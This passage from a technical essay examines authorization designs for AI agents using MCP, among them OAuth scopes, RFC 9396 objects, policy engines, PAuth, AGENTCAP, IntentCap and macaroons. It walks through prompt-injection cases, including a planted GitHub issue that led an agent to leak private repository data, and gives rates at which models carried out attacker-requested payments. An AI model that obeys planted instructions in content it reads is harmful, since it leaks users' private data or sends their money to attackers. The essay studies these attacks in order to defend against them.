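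The separate token can make the file server a confused deputy too. If the server's account at the storage company holds every customer's files, its token gives access to all of them, but the caller supplies the path in each request. The file server then has to check that the customer who sent the path is allowed to access that file, because the storage company no longer can.

Neither remedy would stop the payment to Mallory. Consent for each client controls which programs can obtain a token, but in the invoice task the user knows the client and has approved it. The passthrough ban controls where a token may go, but the agent already sends each token only to the right server. The agent still holds tokens for both servers, and the payment token still works with every tool under `payments:send`. The file server affects the payment server only through a sentence in the model's context. Semgrep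 describes a client's authority as the union of what its connected servers allow, and notes that MCP has no mechanism to limit a request prompted by an email to the email tools.

### An issue in a public repository

GitHub, where programmers store code in public and private repositories, offers an official MCP server. In May 2025, two researchers at the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on agents that use it (*GitHub MCP Exploited*, 2025). Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers filed one containing instructions for an agent. Then, acting as the repository's owner, they asked the assistant Claude Desktop to look at the open issues.

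The assistant, running the model Claude 4 Opus, read the planted issue and followed its instructions. It fetched information from the owner's private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary. The researchers had set up the repositories for the demonstration.

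This attack needed only one server. The agent's GitHub access let it read the public issue, read the private repositories and write to the public repository, all of which the owner could have done. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Willison, in a commentary also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out.

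Invariant Labs concluded that the server's code wasn't at fault and that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching it. That is a fair assessment of the code, but giving the agent access to fewer repositories would have prevented the leak. Invariant Labs' first recommendation is to limit an agent to the repositories it needs. It also published a rule for its own product that stops an agent from working with more than one repository per session.

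Vendors have since closed particular routes for leaking data. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. The scan would probably have missed the salary and the plan to move house that leaked in the demonstration, because neither looks like a credential. Microsoft patched a similar leak in Copilot Studio, its platform for building agents. That leak became public in April 2026. SC Media observes that the patch closed one path for data to leave and didn't fix the underlying problem.

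### Checking the arguments

Software between the model and the tools could check each argument before a call runs. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, looked for such a check in three widely used kits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. The title uses "capability" in yet another sense, since a capability gate is a setting that determines which tools an agent can use.

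All three kits have capability gates, but none checks by default whether the agent may use the values in a call. LangChain confirms that the tool exists and usually that the arguments have the right format, so a stranger's account number passes if it is well formed. Developers can add a human approval step or other checks. Stripe's toolkit limits the kinds of action and relies on the API key's permissions, but forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. The audit covered public code on the agent's side, so a service could still refuse a bad payment.

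To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The call stood in for the output of a steered model. LangChain carried it out on a simulated payment system. ScopeGate, a program Mellafe Zuvic wrote to check calls before they reach the tools, refused the same call. It compares every call with a policy that an operator writes in advance and that no model can alter. The tool must appear in the policy, restricted arguments must match approved values, and payments must stay under a ceiling. Some calls also need a key that prevents the same payment from going through twice. ScopeGate refuses anything else, including any call that causes an error.

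ScopeGate refused all 48 hand-written calls meant to get past it. One had beaten an earlier version by giving an amount that wasn't a number. In another test, the model GLM-5.2 had 40 tries at evading ScopeGate and was told why each refused call had failed. It made 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

Models differ greatly in how often they need such a check. In a companion benchmark that presented the attacker's request as a necessary part of the user's task, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action 60.3% of the time on average, and 15 flagship models 18.9%. Individual rates ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100% for GPT-4o mini. On Mistral Large, the attack worked 45.9% of the time when framed as part of the task, compared with 2.7% for a crude version.

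The tests show that ScopeGate enforces its lists, but somebody has to write the right list. In the invoice task, a list containing only Bob would stop the payment to Mallory. An operator who serves many users would more likely list every approved supplier, and a planted instruction could then redirect Bob's money to another supplier. A $500 ceiling would also let the agent pay Bob $500.

Mellafe Zuvic writes that confused deputies arise when authority and designation "are conflated". Capability researchers say they arise when the two are separated, so that a program receives the name of a resource without the permission to use it. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because Mellafe Zuvic objects to software that treats the model's choice of a target as permission to act on it.

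Another approach is to check where an argument came from. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a program that issues a short-lived signed token for each approved tool call. Its sample policy for a bank allows a single payment within 30 seconds. The token is called a capability, but it names the resource `bank_account/transfers`, which covers a transfer to anyone. The program therefore also records whether each value came from a trusted source, such as the user's instructions, or only from untrusted text. It rejects a payee that appears only in untrusted text.

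In the invoice task, Bob passes the check because the user named him, while Mallory, who appears only in the invoice, doesn't. If the user had asked the agent only to pay invoice 118, Bob's name would also have come only from the invoice. The program would have blocked the correct payment unless another trusted source, such as a list of payees, included him. The sample policy also applies the check to the payee but not the amount, so a planted instruction to pay Bob $9,000 would pass it.

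Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the program on two sets of simulated attacks, with 949 and 1,054 cases. With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded in either set. Across the models and benchmarks tested, the program reduced the share of users' tasks that agents completed under attack by at most 4.18 percentage points. The researchers ran each condition once and wrote the policies for the benchmarks' tools themselves, so a company writing policies for its own tools might do worse.

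### Whether capabilities would have prevented the leak

Semgrep's promise of "No confused deputies" holds in the GitHub case if the agent has a capability only to the public repository. The planted issue could still contain the names of the private repositories, but the agent would have no way to open them. An ordinary access token limited to the public repository would also have stopped the leak. Capabilities have the advantage that nobody would need to set that limit separately. The owner's request already named the public repository, and in a capability system, naming it could also grant permission to use it, as when the shell opens a file for `cat`.

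A capability protects more when it leaves the agent less choice. In Semgrep's example, an agent has permission to read a folder of quarterly reports, and one report contains an instruction to delete every file. The deletion fails because the agent has no permission to delete. But the tool call carries the file's path and the permission's identifier as separate fields, so a planted instruction could still make the agent read a different report in the same folder. Similarly, an agent manipulated this way could do little harm with a capability to pay Bob $100 once, but a capability to make one payment to anyone would let it pay Mallory.

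Some tasks need both repositories. Suppose the owner asks the agent to fix a bug reported in the public repository, and the fix depends on a private library. The agent needs a capability to read the library and another to open pull requests on the public repository. An attacker could plant an issue telling the agent to paste the library's source code into the pull request. The agent would use each capability for exactly what it permits. Rajani and colleagues found that capabilities don't stop this kind of attack.

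Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) proved a related limit for agents in *DelegateGuard*. Their program checks each action against a capability that records who may act, for what purpose, with which operation, on what class of data, and where the data may go. It also checks that nobody has revoked that capability or any it derives from. They showed that if such a program ignores the content and quantity of what the agent sends, it cannot prevent a leak to a permitted destination that outsiders can see.

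One of the two possible pull requests contains a legitimate fix that draws on the private library, and the other contains the library's source code. Both have the same agent, purpose, operation, class of data and destination, so the program must allow both or refuse both. If it refuses both, the agent can't do its job.

The checks work within that limit. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested their program on 45 simulated attacks, which were meant to make agents send data to a forbidden destination, widen their own permissions or act after the user had cancelled the task. One open model attempted the attacker's action in 42 of them and another in 44, and the program blocked every attempt. In 90 longer runs, it cut the rate of leaks from 84.4% to 20%, and the agents still completed all their tasks.

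Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend combining capabilities with content monitoring and rules on releasing confidential data when outsiders can see the destination. A capability can carry some of those rules if it leads to a forwarder like the one Alice made for Bob. An agent that only sorts bug reports might get a capability that lets it mark issues as open or closed but not post text. A planted instruction could still make the agent leak information through its choice of which issues to close, but only a little at a time. The bug fix needs a pull request, which has to contain code, so a person or another program would have to read what the agent wrote before it became public.

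## Authorizing one action on one resource

The payment to Mallory goes through because neither of the agent's tokens limits payments to Bob. A per-call grant would, because it authorizes one action with stated arguments on one stated resource, such as a single $100 payment to Bob.

An authorization server can write the payee and the amount into the token, or the payment server can check them against a set of rules when the call arrives. In a newer design, each server infers the expected calls from the user's own words. In others, a program outside the model issues a short-lived permission for each call. All of these can distinguish a $100 payment from a $9,000 one, but only some can check that the user chose Bob as the payee rather than Mallory.

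### Writing the payment into the token

OAuth has had a format for such grants since 2023. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, define Rich Authorization Requests, in which the client sends the authorization server a list of structured objects as well as, or instead of, scopes. Adapted from the RFC's example of a bank transfer, the object for Bob's payment looks like this, with the account number shortened:

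```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "locations": ["https://pay.example.com/mcp"],
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "USD", "amount": "100.00"},
  "creditorName": "Bob",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "DE0210..."}
}
```

The authorization server turns this object into a consent page, which might read "Pay Bob $100". If the user approves, the server issues a token and makes the approved object available to the payment server, typically by copying it into the token. When the agent calls `send_payment`, the payment server compares the arguments with the object and refuses a call that would pay Mallory or send $9,000. A similar object for the file server could put `invoices/118.pdf` in the `identifier` field, which is for naming one specific resource.

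A client that lists several actions and several resources in one object requests every combination of them, much as it does when it sends a list of scopes with a list of servers. If the agent needed to read invoice 118 and write to a payment log, the client should send two objects. If it listed both actions and both files in one object, it would also be requesting permission to overwrite the invoice.

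The RFC leaves most of an object's contents to each service's designers. Every object must have a type, which determines the other fields it may contain, and the designers define these types. The RFC's `payment_initiation` type is only an example. The authorization server controls how the types are interpreted. For the invoice task, someone at the payment service would have to decide how to describe a payment, publish the type, design its consent page and program the server to enforce each field. The authorization server must refuse any type or field it doesn't recognize. This is a safe default, but it means a general-purpose agent can't make up an object for a server it has just discovered.

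RFC 9396 also lacks a standard way for clients to learn which fields a type requires. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes one, along with a standard error for requests with insufficient authorization details. That error would work roughly like MCP's step-up refusal, but for authorization details instead of scopes.

But a description of the fields wouldn't be enough for the authorization server to interpret them in practice. A company-wide sign-in server may have no record of whether Bob is a valid payee or whether invoice 118 exists. It must either get that information from the payment service in advance or check with the service before issuing each token.

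Whether the object stops Mallory depends on where the client got the payee. If the client copied Bob and $100 from the user's request, the object is correct even if someone has altered the invoice. If the model filled in the fields after reading the invoice, the object may name Mallory, and the user has to notice this on the consent page. The consent page is still better than a prompt in the client, which MCP recommends but does not require, because no token for the payment exists until the user approves.

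The user can also supply the name directly. In one of the RFC's examples, a client asks to read a medical record without knowing its identifier. The user picks the record on the consent page, and the authorization server adds the identifier to the grant. By choosing the record, the user both names it and permits its use, as happens when the shell opens a file for `cat`.

The object for Bob's payment limits the agent to one payment only if the type's definition says so and the payment server keeps a record of payments. Otherwise, the agent could pay Bob $100 repeatedly until the token expired. A client may also request scopes and objects together, and each service decides how to combine them. If the same token had the `payments:send` scope, the object might not restrict the agent at all. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that a service use only one of the two forms.

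*Beyond OAuth* criticizes the approach on two other grounds. A task with many steps needs a new object for each call, so the user ends up confirming every step. The client must also know every value when it makes the request. If the user wants to pay a quarter of a bank balance, the client cannot write the amount into the object until the agent has looked up the balance.

### Deciding when the call arrives

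The payment server could instead accept the broad `payments:send` token and check each call separately. Many organizations keep the rules for such checks in a policy engine, a program that receives a description of a request and answers yes or no. A rule in Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == User::"user-4821",
  action == Action::"send_payment",
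  resource in PayeeGroup::"approved_suppliers"
) when { context.amount <= 500 };
```

The rule lets this user pay any approved supplier up to $500. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so the agent could pay Bob $100 if he were an approved supplier, but couldn't pay him $9,000.

AuthZEN is a standard format for sending authorization questions to any policy engine. Jordan (2026) announced in January, in *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, that the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, had adopted it as a final specification by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions. In the foundation's *Authorization API 1.0*, a question consists of a subject, an action, a resource and some context, and the engine returns a decision.

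Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, show how to build the question from an MCP call. A tool's developer adds a mapping to the tool's description, which might make the `payee` argument the resource and the user ID in the access token the subject. For each call, the MCP server, or a gateway in front of it, fills in the mapping and sends the result to the engine:

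```
{
  "subject":  {"type": "user", "id": "user-4821"},
  "action":   {"name": "send_payment"},
  "resource": {"type": "payee", "id": "Bob"},
  "context":  {"agent": "https://assistant.example.com", "amount": 100}
}
```

The tool runs only if the engine permits the call. The engine checks the user, the agent and the arguments together, whereas a scope check uses only the token and the kind of operation.

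Developers still have to agree on which AuthZEN terms correspond to MCP's tools and resources. A participant on the working group's mailing list objected that no canonical mapping existed. In the same thread, Martin, in *Updated COAZ proposal*, advised against changing MCP's format, partly because some software kits wouldn't support the addition. *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) announced new drafts in July that give every MCP method a default mapping, which a tool's developer can override. These mappings are not yet final, although the AuthZEN format is.

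Another example in the February draft shows how far this is from a capability system. A tool copies a stored object from one location to another, and the mapping produces two questions, whether the user may read the source and whether the same user may write to the destination. As with the `cp` command, the caller supplies two names, and the system looks up the user's permission for each.

A narrow token and a policy engine's decision can both permit the payment to Bob. The authorization server issues the token before the call, and the agent carries it to the payment server, which can verify it without contacting another server. But the token may be out of date. If an employer withdrew the user's right to make payments a minute after approval, a server that checked only the token would still pay Bob. A policy engine would apply the current rules. The payment service can also write those rules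 itself, so the authorization server needs no payment-specific logic. However, the engine's decision applies only to that call at that server, so the agent receives the result of the payment but no permission that it could keep, narrow or give to another agent.

Some designs combine the two. The IETF draft *AuthZEN Token Issuance* (September 2026) has an authorization server consult a policy engine when it issues a token, and the result can affect the token's contents. *MCP Authorization Isn't Enough For AI Agents*, from Curity, which sells identity software, recommends keeping powerful tokens in a vault. When the agent makes a call, the vault checks a policy before releasing the token to the MCP server. The policy might allow an agent to send email only to pre-approved recipients.

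### Whether coarse scopes and a check are enough

Defenders of the current arrangement argue that scopes were never meant to determine alone whether each call is allowed. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, think OAuth is a poor fit for agents, but they agree that scopes record what a user approved and leave the decision on each call to the resource server. Their system checks both the user's existing permissions and the limits on what the user delegated, so a company could let an assistant edit proposals but not budgets without rewriting its rules for staff.

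Cerbos' *MCP authorization standards* argues for adding AuthZEN to OAuth. The policy engine can base its decision on the arguments of a particular call and the identity behind it. A refusal is a protocol error, so the tool can't run and the client can't ignore it. Cerbos sells a policy engine, and its co-founder Olivier co-chairs the AuthZEN working group.

The working group also has a procedure for cases that the rules can't settle alone. OpenID Foundation (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to pay a vendor more than a set threshold. The engine refuses, but its response indicates that someone could approve the payment and what is needed. After a manager approves, the server queries the engine again, and the payment goes ahead only if the engine now permits it. If the rules have changed in the meantime, the manager's approval doesn't override them.

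This is a strong case for checking calls as they arrive. Such checks would limit the damage from most planted instructions without requiring a new consent page for every payment. However, they don't record why the model chose the arguments.

Suppose Bob and Mallory are both approved suppliers. On Monday, the user asks the agent to pay Mallory $100. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay Bob $100, but text an attacker planted in the invoice makes the agent request a payment to Mallory instead. The engine receives the same user, agent, action, payee and amount on both days. If the rules and other records haven't changed, it must make the same decision both times, so it can't block Tuesday's payment without also blocking Monday's.

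More context helps only if it comes from a source the model can't influence. In the February draft's example, an agent looks up a customer, and the context includes the support case the agent is working on. But the model also supplies the case number, as an argument of the tool call, so a steered model could give the number of a case that makes the lookup appear legitimate.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, says the agent layer is responsible for determining whether an action is still what the user wanted. But a planted sentence takes effect in that layer. If the model is treating the sentence as an instruction, the same model can't reliably check whether the user would approve the action.

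*Beyond OAuth* distinguishes general limits, such as a $500 cap on payments, from permission for one particular task. Cedar allows an exact rule for Bob and $100, but someone would have to write such a rule for each task. Amazon already offers a tool that turns ordinary language into Cedar rules, so a system could generate each rule from the user's request. It would have to do so without trusting the agent, which is the problem the next design tries to solve.

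### Deriving the expected call from the task

*Beyond OAuth* proposes Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization (PAuth). When a user submits a task, they authorize exactly the calls it requires. Each server independently determines those calls from the text of the task, rather than relying on the agent to specify them.

In the main example, the user asks an agent to check the balance on a Citi credit card and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase bank account. The procedure is as follows:

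1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent's software sends it to both banks with descriptions of the available tools.
2. A language model at each bank translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. If the program still breaks the restrictions after two retries, the bank authorizes no calls.
3. Ordinary software removes everything that doesn't affect the calls to that bank. What remains is a "slice", a description of the call the bank expects.
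4. The agent requests the card balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records the number and the call that produced it.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides by four, and compares the result with the requested amount.

In simplified form, Chase's slice looks like this:

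```
let bal = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert bal > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", bal / 4)
```

The agent can't invent a balance because it can't forge Citi's signature. If it requests $301 or tries to send the $300 to somebody else, Chase asks the user about that payment instead of making the transfer. The model at the bank sees only the task and the tool descriptions, so a sentence planted in a document the agent reads later can't affect the slice.

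In the invoice task, the user's request already names Bob and $100, so the payment server would expect `send_payment("Bob", 100)`. A call naming Mallory would trigger a question to the user, whatever the invoice contained.

If the user had asked the agent only to "pay invoice 118", the payee and amount would have to come from the invoice's text. When a model must extract a value from text, PAuth represents that value with a placeholder that nothing can match, so the payment server would prompt the user. The agent could instead read the invoice first and propose a more exact task for the user to sign.

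If a file server had a tool that returned the payee and amount as separate fields, it could supply them in a signed envelope, and the payment could go ahead without a request for confirmation. But this would allow the original attack again. If someone had changed the payee on the invoice to Mallory, the file server would sign "Mallory". The payment server could tell from the envelope that the value came from invoice 118, but not whether the invoice was genuine.

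The researchers tested PAuth on AuthBench, a set of 100 tasks in banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping, most of them adapted from the AgentDojo security benchmark. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks without prompting the user. The researchers also made 634 adversarial calls, which changed a payee or amount, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition. PAuth blocked all of them, meaning that it would prompt the user. The results were the same when the tools ran as separate MCP servers.

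The perfect acceptance rate applies to tasks that the researchers had rewritten to be explicit where necessary. One original task was to check and update next month's rent payment, and the rewritten version added that the rent should be 1,200. With the original wording, PAuth accepted 71 tasks without the user's approval and needed it for the other 29. The score on adversarial calls mostly confirms that the software compares values correctly. A server with a correct slice will refuse any call that doesn't match it, so the main uncertainty is whether models translate harder tasks correctly.

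Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found no errors. They argue that a bad translation would usually lead to an unnecessary question rather than a wrong payment, because a wrong payment would require the wrong slice to match the agent's wrong call by accident. This is convincing for random mistakes, but less so for sentences that are easy to misread, because the server's model and the agent's model could make the same error and produce a wrong slice that matches the wrong call.

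PAuth also assumes that the task is unambiguous and that the user reviews it carefully before signing, since the signature replaces all the later approvals. This is less work than approving each call, because 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five. PAuth further assumes that servers report their own data truthfully. Each server also needs access to a language model, which cost $0.002 to $0.038 per task in the tests.

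Servers also have to receive the task text, which would show the payment server that the user keeps invoice 118 with another service. The tested software sent the text to every connected server, so a travel service could have received details of an unrelated payment.

*Beyond OAuth* says that PAuth leaves no permission behind after a task. But the rules PAuth compiles from a slice cover the tool, the arguments, the conditions and the earlier results they depend on, and don't limit how many times the agent can make a call. A payment server would therefore need its own record to stop the agent from paying Bob twice. The proposal also relies on servers to prevent an agent from repeating an authorized call in another session.

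### Issuing a permission for each call

PAuth requires changes at the servers that hold the user's data, or a trusted proxy in front of them. AGENTCAP, the program by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao that checks whether a payee came from a trusted source, runs between the agent and its tools instead. The model proposes a call and declares a purpose, such as `pay_bill`. A policy engine then makes seven checks in order:

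1. The program hasn't suspended the agent for earlier suspicious behavior.
2. The tool appears in the policy's catalogue.
3. Protected arguments, such as the payee, have support from a trusted source.
4. The policy allows the declared purpose for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds valid tokens for any operations that must come first.
7. The new token wouldn't give the agent a forbidden combination of permissions.

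If the call passes, the engine signs a token that identifies the agent, session, action, resource and purpose, and sets an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. A separate gateway verifies the token and forwards the call to the MCP server. Under the sample banking policy, the agent would need a token to check the account balance before it could get one for Bob's payment.

The model writes the declared purpose, so a steered model can declare a false one. The declaration only prevents the agent from using a token issued for one purpose under another, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't treat it as evidence of good intent. The third check stops Mallory, but the token still covers transfers in general, so the program's other components have to ensure that only the approved arguments reach the bank.

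The researchers tested AGENTCAP on two sets of simulated attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. The last column gives the drop in completed tasks when nobody was attacking the agent.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AGENTCAP | Attacks that succeeded with it | Loss in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
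| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 2.0 points |

Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o aimed only to change what the model told the user, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used a tool argument the policy didn't protect, or placed the attacker's value in a field the policy hadn't marked as untrusted. A policy's author could block the last two kinds, but only after noticing the omission.

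The researchers also compared AGENTCAP with Progent, a system in which a language model generates policies for each task, on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Progent stopped about as many attacks, but agents using it completed 59.64% of their tasks under attack, compared with 74.88% for AGENTCAP. Progent's policies often restricted an argument to values the model had predicted, which blocked legitimate calls with other values. Any system that generates exact rules from a user's request could have the same problem.

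AGENTCAP's hand-written policies can also block legitimate work. Its policy checker detected that no agent could delete a customer under one sample policy, because one rule required a permission that another excluded.

With the published values, the trust score also lets an attacker who can't steal the money block the payment to Bob. Agents start at 0.8 by default, and each refused call multiplies the score by 0.7. The sample policy requires at least 0.8 for a payment. If a planted instruction made the model try to pay Mallory first, the refusal would lower the score to 0.56, and AGENTCAP would then refuse the payment to Bob. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so by our calculation the agent would need 79 normal outcomes before it could make a payment. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 trust settings, and a legitimate request went through under all of them,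 so a lower threshold for payments might avoid the problem.

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) goes further by including the arguments in the permission. In its system, IntentCap, a language model proposes a "capability lease", which binds an operation, an object, arguments and a number of uses. A deterministic program then checks every field before the action takes effect. The lease can only narrow what the user authorized, and a lease for one payment would expire on first use.

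IntentCap assigns each field of a lease to one of four sources: the user's request, workflow instructions, the tool's description, or data the agent encounters while working. Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result as an issue in a named GitHub repository. Text from the PDFs may fill the body of the issue, but only the user may supply the repository. If hidden text in a PDF names an attacker's repository, the checker finds no matching words in the user's request and refuses the call. Zheng and colleagues point out that an allowlist can ban particular destinations but can't express the rule that text from the PDF must not determine the destination.

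This addresses the objection to call-time checks. In the invoice task, the user's request would supply Bob and $100, and the invoice could supply a reference number. The payment to Mallory would fail even if Mallory were an approved supplier. As with the other systems, "pay invoice 118" would be harder to handle.

IntentCap accepted no unsafe actions among 3,746 security-sensitive events replayed from four benchmarks, and passed 2,554 of 2,556 applicable checks on legitimate actions. When Zheng and colleagues treated all four sources as one trusted source, the checker accepted 3,593 of 3,823 events it should have refused. This supports their claim that separating the sources matters. But these were replayed events, and the researchers leave to future work attacks on complete running agents, attacks designed to fool IntentCap's labels, and the delay IntentCap adds.

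### What the holder can do with a precise permission

The table applies the six capability tests to the payment in the invoice task.

| Test | RFC 9396 token | Call-time check | PAuth | AGENTCAP token | Capability lease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Designation joined to authority | nearly | no | nearly | no | nearly |
| 2. No ambient authority | if each token holds one grant | no | only between tasks | partly | yes |
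| 3. Attenuation by the holder | no | no | no | only time, number of calls and further delegation | yes, through the checker |
| 4. Delegation | no | no | no | within one session | to subtasks |
| 5. Combining grants | only from one authorization server | no | no | no | no |
| 6. Control over where grants can travel | no | nothing to pass on | nothing to pass on | within one deployment | within one deployment |

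An RFC 9396 token, a signed PAuth task and a capability lease can all identify Bob and the $100. They fall just short of passing the first test because the call still names Bob in a separate argument, which software has to compare with the grant. An object capability would not need this comparison because the call would not name Bob separately.

On the second test, a lease comes closest to a capability, because the checker evaluates each action against a specific lease. With RFC 9396, a client can put several objects into one token, and every request made with that token carries all of them. Under PAuth, a call includes an identifier for its task, but the server accepts the call if any rule for that task matches. AGENTCAP requires the model to declare a purpose, then automatically obtains whatever token the call needs.

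PAuth does not combine grants when Chase uses an envelope from Citi, because Citi's signature certifies a balance and gives no permission to spend money. Similarly, a capability lease uses information from four sources, but all its authority comes from the user.

Suppose the agent wants a bookkeeping agent to make the payment. With an RFC 9396 token, it can only share its token or ask the authorization server for a narrower one. The server has no general method for deciding whether a new object is narrower than the old one because, as Lodderstedt and colleagues explain, the comparison depends on what each type's fields mean. Attenuating Authorization Tokens, a later proposal that builds on RFC 9396, would let the holder make the narrower token. With a call-time check, the agent has nothing to pass on, so the bookkeeping agent would need its own rules. With PAuth, the agent can't rewrite the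 task that the user signed.

AGENTCAP lets an agent pass on a permission. The new token can expire sooner and allow fewer calls, but it must cover the same action and resource. An agent with a token for transfers can't narrow it to a token for transfers to Bob. A lease can become narrower in other ways when an agent hands work to a subtask.

Both systems control where permissions can go because every call passes through software that all parties trust, much as an operating system keeps capabilities separate from data. If the bookkeeping agent belonged to another company, that shared software might not exist. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao list delegation between independently run agents and servers as future work.

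A permission can be limited to one action on one resource without being a capability. An RFC 9396 token for one $100 payment to Bob protects the user's money far better than `payments:send`, but the agent can't make a separate grant for a helper that works on the payment.

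## Handing on part of a grant

Suppose the invoice agent starts a second agent, the helper, to extract the payee and amount from invoice 118. The helper should be able to read only that file. The invoice agent's access token has the scope `files:read`, so a copy of it would let the helper read all 2,000 files. The file server also couldn't tell the two agents apart, and the user couldn't revoke one agent's access without revoking the other's.

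OAuth's solution is for the agent to ask the authorization server for another token. Capability systems let the agent make the smaller grant itself.

### Asking the authorization server

RFC 8693, an OAuth standard from 2020, defines token exchange, in which a client sends the authorization server one token and receives another. The request for the helper might look like this, with the tokens shortened:

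```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=eyJhbGci...
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=eyJoZWxw...
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Ffiles.example.com%2Fmcp
&scope=files%3Aread
```

The subject token is the invoice agent's access token, and the actor token identifies the helper. If its policy allows the exchange, the authorization server issues a new token that decodes to something like this:

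```
{
  "sub":   "user-4821",
  "aud":   "https://files.example.com/mcp",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "act":   {"sub": "helper",
            "act": {"sub": "invoice-agent"}}
}
```

The `act` field lists the helper as the party now acting for the user and the invoice agent, nested inside it, as an earlier actor. The file server can log which agent read the invoice, and the authorization server can make the helper's token expire sooner than the original.

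The nested entries are only informational for access decisions, though, and don't prove that the helper's authority falls within the invoice agent's (Niyikiza, 2026, *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*). An authorization server could keep a full history of its exchanges, but *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), a survey for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, reports no known deployment that exposes one. The standard also doesn't require a server to revoke the helper's token when it revokes the invoice agent's.

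The scope is a bigger problem for the helper. `files:read` is the narrowest scope that permits reading invoice 118, so the token exchange produces another token that covers all 2,000 files. An RFC 9396 object could name the one invoice, but only if the file service had defined a type for this. Each new helper also needs another request to the authorization server, which has to be online.

MCP uses token exchange for a different purpose in its Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, which became stable on 18 June 2026, according to mcp.directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained* (2026). When an employee connects two applications through OAuth, the company's identity provider (the service behind its sign-in page) doesn't see the connection, as the IETF draft behind the extension explains. The extension lets that provider decide which clients reach which servers:

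1. The employee signs in to the identity provider as usual.
2. The MCP client asks the provider, through a token exchange, for access to a particular MCP server.
3. If company policy allows it, the provider signs a short-lived statement. In the description in Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, the statement means that this user, through this client, may reach this server.
4. The client gives the statement to the MCP server's authorization server and receives an ordinary access token.

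No consent page appears, and an administrator can add or remove access for the whole company from one console. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the provider can also control which scopes the client gets. This is useful to a security team but doesn't help the invoice agent, because the statement identifies a server, not a file, and the final token has ordinary scopes. If the helper ran as its own client, the company would have to approve it first.

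### Narrowing a grant without asking anyone

Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014, are tokens that any holder can restrict without contacting the issuer. They use HMAC, a keyed hash function that turns a key and a message into a short string called a tag. Anyone with the key can recompute the tag, but nobody can recover the key from the tag.

Suppose the file server issues macaroons instead of OAuth tokens. It keeps a secret key, *K*, and computes a tag for the invoice agent's grant:

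```
id = "grant 77: read any file of user-4821"
T0 = HMAC(K, id)
```

The agent receives `id` and `T0`. To make a macaroon for the helper, it adds two restrictions, which macaroon users call caveats. It hashes each one with the previous tag as the key:

```
c1 = "path = invoices/118.pdf"
T1 = HMAC(T0, c1)

c2 = "time < 2026-12-05T11:30Z"
T2 = HMAC(T1, c2)
```

The agent sends the helper `id`, `c1`, `c2` and `T2`, and keeps `T0` and `T1` to itself. When the helper asks for the invoice, the file server starts from *K*, recomputes all three tags in order, and compares the last one with the `T2` it received. It then checks that the request satisfies both caveats.

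Suppose the helper tries to keep reading after 11:30. If it deletes `c2`, the request will need `T1`, which the helper doesn't have and can't compute from `T2`. If it changes the path in `c1`, every later tag changes too. It can add a third caveat, because `T2` is the only key it needs for that, but the first two still apply. If the new caveat named another file, no request could satisfy all three. The helper can therefore narrow the grant further, perhaps for a helper of its own, but can't widen it.

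An extra condition, called a caveat, can only reduce what a macaroon permits, so nobody has to compare the new grant with the old one. The server only has to be able to interpret the caveats.

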